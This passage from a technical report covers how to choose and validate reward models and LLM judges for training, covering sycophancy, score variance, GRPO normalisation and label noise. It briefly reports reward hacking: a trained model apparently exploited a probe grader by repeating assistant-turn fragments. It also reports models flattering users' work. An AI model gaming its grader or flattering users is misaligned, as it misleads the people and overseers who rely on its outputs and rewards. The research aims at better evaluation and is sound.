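A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can build an environment where that shortcut favors the worse response. In the numerical example, the developer would keep only comparisons where the flattering response is inaccurate. The flattering grader's agreement then ranges from 40% with the panel on everyday prompts to 62% with ordinary users on specialist prompts, so the grader no longer looks stable.

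But ordinary users' labels on specialist prompts still favour it by 62% to 38%, because those users follow the same cue. The correct label has to come from another source, such as how the items were made. A developer who adds a factual error and some flattery to a correct answer knows which version is worse without asking a rater.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used language-model rewrites to isolate sycophancy, length and three other features. Its agreement figures show that human labels may be a weak guide to some of these features. A unanimous verdict from three people counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. People averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, but 85.7% on vagueness. Individual raters evidently disagree about flattery, even if the average rater likes it.

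The test also needs items where the flattering response is better, because otherwise a grader that always penalises flattery would score 100%. Reversing a cue can expose only shortcuts that someone has thought of.

### Raters with more time or expertise

Better raters help by raising c. Suppose that more time and access to sources raise ordinary users' c to 30 on everyday prompts and 22 on specialist ones. The truthful grader then agrees with them 80% of the time on everyday prompts and 72% on specialist ones. Its lowest agreement anywhere is now 72%, so it beats the flattering grader on the worst-group criterion.

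Expertise helps only when it concerns the question asked. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective about equally often, and knowing more about AI didn't significantly protect them from the effect of sycophancy. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o worked on model behaviour professionally, but they couldn't say precisely what was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them.

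Raters given extra time may also keep using a bad rule of thumb. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines people who judge whether a text is faithful to its source. A strict rater should reject a summary if one of its ten claims is unsupported, but a rater who goes by the overall impression may accept it. To test for this, an accurate judge checks each claim, and the raters' verdicts are compared with two scores, one for whether every claim is supported and one for the share of claims that are. If the verdicts track the second score at least as closely as the first, the raters are probably too lenient. This test can reveal an error that all the raters make, but only where a text divides into claims that the judge can check reliably.

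### Items with verifiable answers

The company could add a fifth environment of questions whose answers it has checked, with the flattering response correct half the time. The truthful grader would score 100% there and the flattering one 50%. Across all five environments, the truthful grader would then have a higher mean (76.4 against 66), a higher minimum (58 against 50) and a smaller worst regret (12 against 50).

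The variance criterion can still select the wrong grader, as it did with the arithmetic and the condolence letters. The truthful grader's variance rises to 191, while the flattering grader's is 64, so any β above about 0.08 selects the flattering one. Verified items are therefore more useful as a separate test that every candidate must pass than as another column in the variance calculation.

Checking answers against evidence is expensive, but a panel of judges is a poor substitute because its members can make the same mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels whose members accept the same corrupted facts. It proposes checking only the approvals most likely to be wrong, which would save money but requires predicting which ones those are.

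A good result on verified items may also be weak evidence of how a grader handles other prompts. Naveed and Fain found that the ordinary model and the two sycophantic versions differed by up to 51 points in accuracy under pressure, but hardly at all in how they reviewed users' work. When a user said they really liked a piece of writing or mathematics, the feedback became more positive in 90% to 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The study tested models answering users rather than graders, but a grader could be just as inconsistent, for example by marking every sum correctly but preferring a condolence letter that flatters its author.

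## Whether the chosen grader suits the job it is given

A grader can share none of its raters' errors and agree equally often with every group but still do its job badly, because agreement on pairs depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and filtering a dataset depends on how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

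Pair agreement suits best-of-n sampling better, because only the order of responses to one prompt matters there. Even so, it counts every misordered pair equally, though some matter more than others. Suppose a grader ranks four responses and gets five of the six pairs right. It still picks the best response unless the pair it got wrong is the top two.

### How far apart the scores are

In reinforcement learning, how much a response's probability changes depends on how far its score is from the average score of the model's responses to that prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's scores for those responses have low variance, the training objective is flat, however accurate the reward model is. A model can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a less accurate one.

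A short calculation shows why. Leaving out the drift penalty, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters is

average of (r − mean r) × ∇log π(y|x),

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change that would make response y more likely. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most the standard deviation of r times the typical (root-mean-square) length of ∇log π. If the scores are nearly equal, the first factor is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

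In this invented example, a model gives four responses a probability of 25% each, and their true quality is 4, 3, 2 and 1. Three graders score the responses, and the model takes one training step of the same nominal size with each grader.

| Grader | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Probability of best response after one step | Average quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6 of 6 | 35.0% | 2.81 |
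| Narrow | 2.03, 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 | 6 of 6 | 25.1% | 2.50 |
| Wide, with one error | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 5 of 6 | 27.3% | 2.73 |

The first two graders would show identical agreement on every pairwise test, but the model learns about 100 times faster from the first. It also learns faster from the grader that makes a mistake than from the narrow one.

With unlimited steps and no drift penalty, the narrow grader would eventually produce a better model than the grader with the error, because its model would always give the best response instead of the second-best. With a drift penalty, the spacing of the scores also affects the final model. The best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of implicit rewards. With β = 1, the wide grader makes the best response 20 times as likely as the worst, and the narrow grader makes it only 1.03 times as likely.

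The variance depends on the model as well as the grader. A grader might separate wrong answers from right ones but give all right answers nearly the same score. That suits a model that gets half its answers right, but a model that gets nearly everything right would learn little from it. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can work well for one language model and produce a flat objective for another. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. So before choosing a grader for training, a developer should sample several responses to each prompt from the model to be trained and check how much the grader's scores differ.

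### What normalisation changes

Many training algorithms rescale the scores first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the scores for a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each score r with

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

After normalisation, the wide and narrow graders both give 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the model learns equally fast from either. Normalisation therefore removes the problem if two graders differ only in scale. It can't help if all the scores in a group are equal, because there is no difference to enlarge.

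Normalisation also enlarges noise. If each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the wide grader's ranking is unaffected, but the narrow grader puts neighbouring responses in the wrong order 36% of the time. After normalisation, these reversed differences look as large as real ones.

A judge can rank the same responses differently each time it scores them. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and repeated the scoring 16 times. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the 16 rankings agreed, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.614, and they conjecture that stable training needs about 0.9. However, all eight responses came from the same small model, so many may have been about equally good. If so,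 changes in their ranking would do little harm.

One stray score can also distort the rest of its group. If four responses score 8, 7, 8 and 7, their normalised scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If the judge mistakenly gives the last response a 1, the normalised gap between an 8 and a 7 shrinks from 2 to 0.34. To address this, Patel and colleagues treat the score as a series of thresholds (at least 2, at least 3 and so on) and normalise each threshold separately. The stray score doesn't affect the threshold that separates 7 from 8, so the gap there stays at 2 before any later rescaling. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the better of their two versions averaged 0.481 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.469 with GRPO.

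### An accurate judge that gave nearly constant rewards

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges on a fixed test and then used the same types of judge to supply rewards in training. Each science question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge marked as satisfied. Some judges wrote a verdict on each criterion. Others were probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal activity and output the probability that a criterion is satisfied. The probes were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, which were also treated as the correct answers in the test.

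The paper then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO several times, changing only the judge. GPT-4o scored the trained models on 100 new questions. Accuracy on the fixed test is measured by macro-F1, which averages performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. The rewards come from eight groups of four responses saved at the end of training.

| Judge | Accuracy on fixed test | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Trained model's score |
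|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | **0.643** |
| 8B probe | **0.864** | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

Before training, the model scored 0.232. The larger probe was more accurate on the fixed test, but training with it produced the worse model. Xie and colleagues suggest that its nearly constant rewards gave GRPO too little signal. A 4-billion-parameter probe fits the same pattern. Its accuracy was 0.851, and the model trained with it scored 0.588.

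The result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory but doesn't confirm it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even differences of 0.0005 can lead to large updates. The trouble may be that differences this small are poor indicators of quality. The judge with written verdicts had the largest spread but came second, so spread alone doesn't explain the ranking. Each judge was also used in only one training run, and the 95% intervals for the two probes' models, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, just overlap.

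The comparison between probes and written verdicts is less fair than the one between the two probes, because the probes had learned to imitate GPT-4o, which then graded the final models. A blind human check did find an improvement. People preferred the model trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, and preferred the untrained one in 6.

### Responses change during training

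The 8B probe's constant rewards could have resulted from training rather than caused its failure. The probe gave an average reward of 1.000, but GPT-4o gave the model trained with it only 0.506. Although these scores are for different questions, the gap suggests the model had learned to write responses that the probe overrates. One response repeated fragments of the text that marks the start of an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o gave it zero. If the model found such a weakness early in training, the rewards would have reached their maximum and stopped varying.

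That would be an extreme case of response shift, and Xie and colleagues also measured a milder one. The 1.7B probe's fixed test contained reference answers and responses from a Qwen model. When they added responses to the same questions from two other model families, without changing the probe, its accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half the responses in the larger set were the original ones, so its accuracy on the new ones was probably below 0.741. The measured drop is larger than the one LeVine and colleagues found when they translated responses, although the measures differ.

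Training effectively selects responses that exploit the grader, and responses from other model families still aren't selected that way. A developer can check for exploitation by pausing training at intervals, collecting independent labels for the current model's responses and remeasuring the grader's agreement with them. If the rewards keep rising while the independent labels don't improve, the grader is no longer useful. The surest test is to train a small model with each candidate grader and compare the results, as Xie and colleagues did. Their runs with the 1.7B probe and the written-verdict judge took between 9 and 11 hours, which is practical for a short list of graders but not for a hundred.

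### Filtering across prompts

Suppose a developer has two responses to each of two prompts and keeps the two responses that a grader scores highest. Human raters gave the responses to the first prompt 4 and 3, and the responses to the second prompt 2 and 1. If the grader's scores equal the human ratings, the developer keeps both responses to the first prompt, and their average rating is 3.5. Another grader gives the same scores but adds 5 to both responses to the second prompt. It still ranks the two responses to each prompt correctly, but the developer now keeps both responses to the second prompt, and their average rating is 1.5.

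Bradley-Terry training leaves such constants undetermined, so pair accuracy can't show whether a reward model suits this job. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a direct test in *Poolwise*. The grader selects a fixed share of a pool of responses, and the developer then uses separate labels to measure the average quality of the selection.

They also tested whether training can improve the selection. HelpSteer, a public dataset, has helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 for four responses to each prompt. If a reward model gives response j a score r_j and its rating is h_j, the average squared error for a prompt splits into two parts:

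average of (r_j − h_j)² = variance of the errors within the prompt + (mean r − mean h)².

The first part covers how the four responses differ, and the second covers the general level of scores on that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models with both parts, some with another prompt's mean rating in the second part, and some with the first part alone. Each model then selected 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts. The table gives averages over five runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

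| Training | Pair accuracy | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt means | 0.753 | **3.345** |
| Shuffled prompt means | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| No prompt means | **0.761** | 3.226 |
| Random selection | – | 2.850 |

The model trained without prompt means has higher pair accuracy, but the responses it selects are rated 0.118 points lower on average than those selected by the model with the correct means. This gap is only 3% of the scale, but the model with the correct means improves on random selection by about a third more than the other model does. It also selected higher-rated responses in all five runs, and the same was true with a smaller model.

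Pair accuracy and selection quality don't always conflict. When the researchers trained on pairs from a related dataset, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the correct means had the highest pair accuracy of the three and also selected best. A developer therefore has to measure both, because the less accurate grader may not filter better.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

Removing the constants seems sensible if they are arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write 12 extra responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those responses from each candidate's score. This doesn't change how the candidates for any one prompt are ranked.

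It made the selection worse with all six reward models in the main test, lowering the average rating of the selected responses on HelpSteer by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest loss was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model that did so well on RMGAP. Half of its selection changed, and the responses it dropped had an average rating of 3.31, while their replacements averaged 2.65. That removed about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Two recent prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

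The subtraction does harm because some prompts have better responses than others. In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in ratings is between prompts. The raw scores reflect some of these differences, even when the training objective doesn't require them to, and the subtraction removes that information. GRPO makes a similar subtraction but does no such harm, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

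A developer may not want the selection with the highest average, since it can leave difficult prompts with no examples. Keeping the best response to every prompt avoids this and makes the constants irrelevant. It is also unclear whether a better selection produces a better model. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model once on data filtered by raw scores and once on data filtered by adjusted scores, and automated judging showed no clear preference between the results. The judges often changed their verdict when the two responses swapped places, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

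A fixed threshold has the same weakness as a pooled selection. For each of six reward models, the researchers set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of HelpSteer's prompts. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of the responses in another dataset.

Finished models can be compared safely as long as they all answer the same prompts, because the per-prompt constants in their scores then cancel. When five models answered different mixes of prompts, their ranking by average score changed in up to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model.

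### Uncertain graders and multiple criteria

Some training methods penalise variance in the scores of a single response. This sounds like the variance criterion, but the quantities are different.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalise uncertainty about the score. They trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and the ten gave the same response noticeably different scores. Their method uses the average score R and the variance σ² across the ten, and maximises the average of

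R − σ² log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This is the usual drift penalty with σ² in place of the constant β, so the model drifts less where the graders disagree. Suppose two responses start with equal probability, the first with R = 2 and σ² = 4, and the second with R = 1 and σ² = 1. An ordinary penalty with β = 1 would give the first response a probability of 73%, but the variance-aware penalty gives it about 33%.

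The paper's general formula for the best model makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref × e^(R/βσ²). The formula omits a constant that must be subtracted from R before dividing. Without that constant, adding 5 to every score would change the model's relative preferences.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a closely related version of the method is no more likely than ordinary training to leave the model worse than it started. In a simulation with three possible responses, that risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that scoring errors are independent and average zero. If all ten reward models overrate flattery, σ² is small and the method offers no protection, just as ensembles don't remove shared errors.

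Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise unevenness across criteria. A medical answer might score well for communication and badly for completeness, and an average lets one make up for the other. They normalise each criterion's scores within the group to get Z₁, …, Z_M, and combine them as

−(1/k) log( average of e^(−kZ) ) ≈ mean of Z − (k/2) × variance of Z.

Zou and colleagues' formula for ratings by different users has the same form. With k = 1, a response with scores of 1 and −1 gets −0.43, while a response with two scores of 0 gets 0. When k is very large, only the lowest-scoring criterion affects the result.

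Montero and colleagues also tried subtracting β times the variance directly, which can reproduce the levelling-down problem. With β = 1, raising a criterion's score lowers the total once that score is more than half a point above the response's average. The first formula avoids this because raising any criterion's score always raises the result.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the first formula reached a best score of 0.254, averaged over five runs, compared with 0.207 when the criteria were normalised and averaged. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.217 and 0.042. The gain is much smaller over a model trained with a judge that gives one overall score, which reached 0.242 at its best and 0.143 at the end. A noisy criterion is also a risk, because a low score may come from the judge rather than the response. When Montero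 and colleagues replaced one criterion's labels with coin flips, that criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and 2.10 times when only the worst criterion counted.

The two methods can treat the same response in opposite ways. If ten graders all agree that an answer is accurate but incomplete, Banerjee and colleagues' penalty is small and Montero and colleagues' is large. If the ten disagree about an answer judged on only one criterion, Banerjee and colleagues' penalty is large and Montero and colleagues' is zero. Neither method measures whether a grader agrees with raters equally often in different environments.

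### Which variance should be high or low

| What varies | Training | Best-of-n | Filtering across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one model's responses to the same prompt | High, if the differences reflect quality | Only the order matters | Should match real differences in quality |
| Average scores for different prompts | No effect under GRPO | No effect | Should match real differences in quality |
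| One judge's repeated scores for the same response | Low | Low | Low |
| Scores for the same response from separately trained copies of a grader | Low | Low | Low |
| Scores for the same response on different criteria | Low, if every criterion is essential | Low, if every criterion is essential | Low, if every criterion is essential |
| A grader's agreement with raters in different environments | Low, among accurate graders | Low, among accurate graders | Low, among accurate graders |

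## Measuring the criteria with limited labels

In practice, agreement is measured on a limited number of labels, so each figure contains some sampling error. These errors largely cancel in an average, but they push the lowest figure down and the variance up. The worst-group and variance criteria therefore need the most careful measurement.

### Why the lowest figure is too low

Suppose a grader's true agreement is 70% in each of eight groups, and a company has 100 labels per group. The standard error of each group's figure is

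√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points.

The average over the eight groups is correct on average, with a standard error of only 1.6 points. The lowest of the eight figures is expected to fall 1.42 standard errors, or 6.5 points, below the truth, at about 63.5%. The highest should be about as far above it, so the company would see a gap of about 13 points between groups that the grader serves equally well. A group with only 25 labels has a standard error of 9.2 points, so it can even more easily look like the worst-served group by chance.

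In the company's table, B's lowest figure is 72 and D's is 68. If those are the true values and the company measures them with 100 labels per environment, testing each grader on separate comparisons, B's lowest measured figure would be higher than D's only about two times in three. On ordinary users' specialist prompts, the company would need about 1,050 labels per grader for the 4-point gap to equal two standard errors.

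Testing both graders on the same comparisons requires fewer labels, because only the comparisons where their verdicts differ affect the gap between them. If they differ on 20% of comparisons, about 500 labels are enough.

### Noise in the variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that when the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of groups minus one,

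expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the eight-group example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 21 squared points, so the measured variance averages 21. The correction is to estimate the sampling variance, subtract it from the measured variance and replace any negative result with zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces it to work by Cochran in 1954.

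With 100 labels per environment, the correction changes the variances in the company's table as follows:

| Grader | Measured variance | Average sampling variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168 | 16 | 152 |
| D | 60 | 17 | 43 |
| B | 7 | 19 | 0 |
| C (length rule) | 0 | 25 | 0 |

B's figures vary less than they usually would from noise alone, so these labels provide no evidence that its agreement varies. B and the length rule now tie on variance, and B ranks higher for every penalty weight β because its mean is higher. They tie only because the company has so few labels. With 10,000 labels per environment, B's corrected variance would be about 6.5, and the length rule would rank higher again for any β above about 3.

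Analysts often get an interval for the variance by resampling the labels many times and recalculating it. Lum and colleagues warn that resampling adds the sampling noise a second time. In the eight-group example, the resampled variances would average about 42. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling. On a public dataset about adults' incomes, differences between groups were statistically significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected one.

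Shuffling is a simpler check. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, pool the data from all environments, randomly split it into artificial environments and recalculate their measure of instability. A company can do the same with agreement. If agreement varies no more across the real environments than across the shuffled ones, the company has no evidence that the grader works better in some environments than in others.

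### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest score also favours lucky candidates. Suppose 20 graders all have a true agreement of 70%, and the company measures each with 400 labels. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the highest score should be about 74.3% if the errors are independent. If the company tests all the graders on the same comparisons and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score should be about 73%.

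Under the worst-group criterion, the two biases work in opposite directions. If each of the 20 graders is tested on eight groups with 100 labels per group, the highest of the 20 minimums is typically about 68%. This is close to the true 70% only because the biases nearly cancel with these numbers of graders and groups.

The company can avoid this bias by measuring the winner again with labels it did not use to make the choice. If it then uses those labels to choose a different grader, it needs new labels to measure that one.

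### How researchers test on unseen environments

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways to choose a model for an environment it has not been trained on:

- Pooled validation sets aside some data from every training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of it. This assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones.
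- Leave-one-out validation trains a model without one environment, tests it there, and repeats this for each environment. The settings with the best average win. This assumes that old and new environments come from the same wider population.
- Target access picks the model that does best on labelled examples from the new environment itself.

They applied each method to nine training algorithms on seven image collections, with 20 random choices of settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in the unseen environments.

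| Selection method | Plain average-loss training | Training for the worst group | Best alternative to plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Target access | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, and they warn that inconsistent tuning can make one algorithm look better than another.

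Leave-one-out validation did worse than pooled validation, but for plain training, most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. That collection has only two training environments, so leaving one out leaves just one to learn from. On the other six collections, the gap is 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 across all seven.

Like V-REx, invariant risk minimization lost its advantage on Colored MNIST under pooled validation. It scored 51.8%, versus 70.2% with target access.

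A company choosing a grader can collect labels from its own users, even though access to target data gives researchers an unfair advantage in a benchmark. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that labelling a few target examples is feasible, and that deploying a model without checking it on such examples is unrealistic.

### Later proposals for validation

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, choose the model with the lowest value of

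0.8 × loss + 0.2 × difference between environments in the model's internal features.

Compared with pooled validation, this improved the results of 7, 8 and 9 out of 12 algorithms on three image collections. These counts overstate the benefit. On the collection where seven algorithms improved, the losses outweighed the gains, and average accuracy over all 12 fell by 0.4 points. Lyu and colleagues also set the 0.2 by hand and have no automatic way to choose it.

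*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) validates models on altered copies of the data when only one environment is available. It reports that this leads to clearly better choices of method than validating on unaltered data. A company with one prompt set could similarly reword its prompts, but this would not give it a new population of raters.

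*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) comes closest to testing a rule that sets an accuracy floor and then prefers stability. The rule shortlists the 16 most accurate of 64 settings, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-out mean minus standard deviation. Zaveri developed the rule on two image collections and finalized it before testing it on two others.

In the 14 new environments, the rule scored an average of 0.10 points higher than pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better in five environments, by up to 2.7 points, and worse in nine, by up to 4.3 points. An earlier rule that gave equal weight to the mean and the minimum lowered accuracy on product reviews by 0.34 points and had no clear effect on images.

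These results are a reason not to expect much from stability rules, but they may not apply to graders. Zaveri's candidates were versions of one model with different settings, while candidate graders may include a scalar model and several prompted judges that differ far more from one another.

### Leaving out raters and prompts

Finished graders need no retraining, so a company can use leave-one-out to test its selection rule. It chooses a grader without one rater group or prompt set, then checks how well that grader does on what it left out. In the company's table, the results are as follows:

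| Left out | Choice by mean | Choice by lowest figure | Chosen grader's average on what was left out | Best average there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | A | A | 69 | 73 (B) |
| Paid panel | B | B | 77 | 87 (A) |
| Specialist prompts | A | A | 72 | 74 (B and D) |
| Everyday prompts | B or D | B | 76 (B) or 80 (D) | 84 (A) |

Without labels from ordinary users, both rules and regret choose A, which serves those users worst of the three real graders. None of these rules can protect a group if the company has no labels from it.

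If the company leaves out only ordinary users' specialist prompts, the remaining data still include ordinary users and specialist prompts. To simulate new raters with new kinds of prompts, it has to choose using only the panel's everyday prompts. It would again choose A, whose agreement would fall from 90% to 60%.

Crossing means every rater group judges every prompt set, ideally on the same comparisons. If the panel had judged only everyday prompts and the users only specialist ones, the company would see A's 30-point drop but could not tell how much of it came from the raters and how much from the prompts. In the full table, A loses 6 points when only the prompts change and 12 when only the raters change. The remaining 12 points are lost only when both change. B and D have no such extra loss.

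But with 100 labels per environment, the standard error of that extra 12 points is about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. The company also can't save money by leaving one environment unlabelled and adding up the separate effects, because that would predict 72% for A on ordinary users' specialist prompts instead of 60%.

Leave-one-out also works with individual raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater better matches the others. This requires raters to have labeled items in common. *AltRA-Test* removes that requirement by repeatedly drawing several human labels per item, replacing one with the judge's, and checking that agreement does not get meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough for this test. But both tests check only whether a judge can stand in for a rater from the same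 population. It is harder to determine which of two good graders will suit a different population.

### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the correct verdict when the input changes. Of the ten changes it tests, five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

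A sign-flip test checks whether a change systematically lowers the model's confidence. For each comparison, the test subtracts the model's confidence after the change from its confidence before. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the overall drop is at least as large as the real one.

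Testing 26 reward models on ten changes takes 260 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 13 would raise a false alarm if every model were sound. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduces false alarms by sorting the p-values and requiring stronger evidence when few of them are small. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses below a chosen limit. Zang and colleagues use a version that adapts the threshold to each group of tests.

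On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, while adding quotation marks or similar emphasis to the prompt did so for only two. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model that did well on RMGAP, showed no significant loss from any change to the prompt but a clear loss from synonyms and translation.

A clean audit is not enough to select a grader, because the length rule would pass all five prompt tests. Small samples also produce fewer significant results, so choosing the model with the fewest detected weaknesses can favor one that was poorly tested.

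Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once on altered data. The more weaknesses a reward model had, the more the alterations harmed the language model trained with it, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But the researchers had picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among typical candidates.

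### Separating grader and item effects

At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

expected score = overall level + grader effect + effect of the model being graded + item effect + grader-by-item effect.

They calculate this on a continuous scale and convert it to the scores graders give. The grader effect measures whether a judge is generally stricter than people, and the grader-by-item effect measures whether it treats particular questions differently. An ordinary agreement statistic combines the two. In one of their examples, agreement looked very poor mainly because people gave higher scores throughout, and removing that constant difference raised it substantially.

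A company could adapt the model to predict whether a grader agrees with a rater, including effects for the rater group, the prompt set and their combination. The most useful feature would be partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average, much as Raj's calibration does for individuals. With the corrected variances, pooling raises the lowest estimate from 60 to about 62 for A, from 68 to 71 for D and from 72 to 75 for B. This offsets the downward bias of minimums, but it could also hide genuinely poor agreement with a small group. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the model only on simulated data, so their examples don't show how well it would fit real graders.

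### Metric Match

Labels from specialists can be expensive, so it may help to choose carefully which items they label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) start with scores for every item from the judge and several other language models. They draw 20 random subsets and keep the one where the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to its correlation on the full set. People then label only that subset.

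Across 75 combinations of judge and rating task, this method reduced the average error in estimating the judge's correlation with human ratings by 18.7%. It needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy, so about 68 labels could replace 100.

The benefit is less dependable for a company that does this only once. When Unell and colleagues averaged error over 40 trials, Metric Match had lower error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was largest with very few labels and had mostly disappeared by 50 labels.

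Unell and colleagues do not use the method to choose between judges. Random selection is the safer default for comparing graders, because a subset that suits one judge may not suit another, and using a different subset for each would lose the advantage of shared comparisons.

### Control graders

A rule that ranks a control grader first is faulty or is working from faulty labels. Different controls test for different problems:

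- One that always prefers the longer response exposes rules that reward stability too much.
- A fixed ranking that ignores the prompt exposes rules that rely on paraphrase consistency.
- A copy of a good candidate with some verdicts replaced by coin tosses exposes levelling down.
- One that always prefers the more flattering response exposes errors that all raters share.

The flattering control can win even under a sensible rule, as it did against the truthful grader. When this happens, the company should collect better labels instead of changing the rule. A rule that passes every control may still be bad.

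### A procedure

The methods fit together as follows. No study has tested the whole procedure on graders.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Before seeing results, fix the environments, criterion, penalty weight, accuracy floor and tie-break. | Reasoned proposal. In the company's table, different weights can select any of the four candidates. |
| 2. Have every rater group judge the same comparisons, and let raters accept both responses. | Crossing is a reasoned proposal. Experiments on rating indeterminacy support letting raters accept both. |
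| 3. Add control graders, and reject any rule that ranks one first. | Reasoned proposal. |
| 4. Remove candidates below the floor and any that another candidate matches or beats everywhere. | Zaveri tested a similar shortlist on image classifiers and found no reliable gain. |
| 5. Correct the variances for noise, and report the whole table with intervals. | Lum and colleagues tested the correction in simulations and on income data. |
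| 6. Repeat the choice without each rater group and each prompt set. | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested leave-one-out on image classifiers, where it did worse than pooled validation. |
| 7. Measure the winner and any close rival on fresh labels from the intended users. | Follows from the bias in winners' scores. Target access also gave the best results for image classifiers. |

Suppose the company decides in advance to score each grader by its mean minus 0.03 times its corrected variance, with a floor 3 points below the highest mean. If two graders are within one standard error, the one with higher agreement on fresh labels from ordinary users wins. The company then collects 100 labels per environment and gets the agreement figures used throughout, with these approximate 95% intervals:

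| Grader | Panel, everyday | Panel, specialist | Users, everyday | Users, specialist | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 ± 6 | 84 ± 7 | 78 ± 8 | 60 ± 10 | 78 ± 4 | 73.4 |
| D | 86 ± 7 | 80 ± 8 | 74 ± 9 | 68 ± 9 | 77 ± 4 | **75.7** |
| B | 78 ± 8 | 76 ± 8 | 74 ± 9 | 72 ± 9 | 75 ± 4 | 75.0 |
| C (length rule) | 55 ± 10 | 55 ± 10 | 55 ± 10 | 55 ± 10 | 55 ± 5 | 55.0 |

The length rule comes last and falls below the floor. A damaged copy of B with 72% agreement everywhere would score 72, so it would not win either. D leads B by 0.7 points, but if they disagree on a fifth of comparisons, the standard error of the gap between their means is about 2.2 points.

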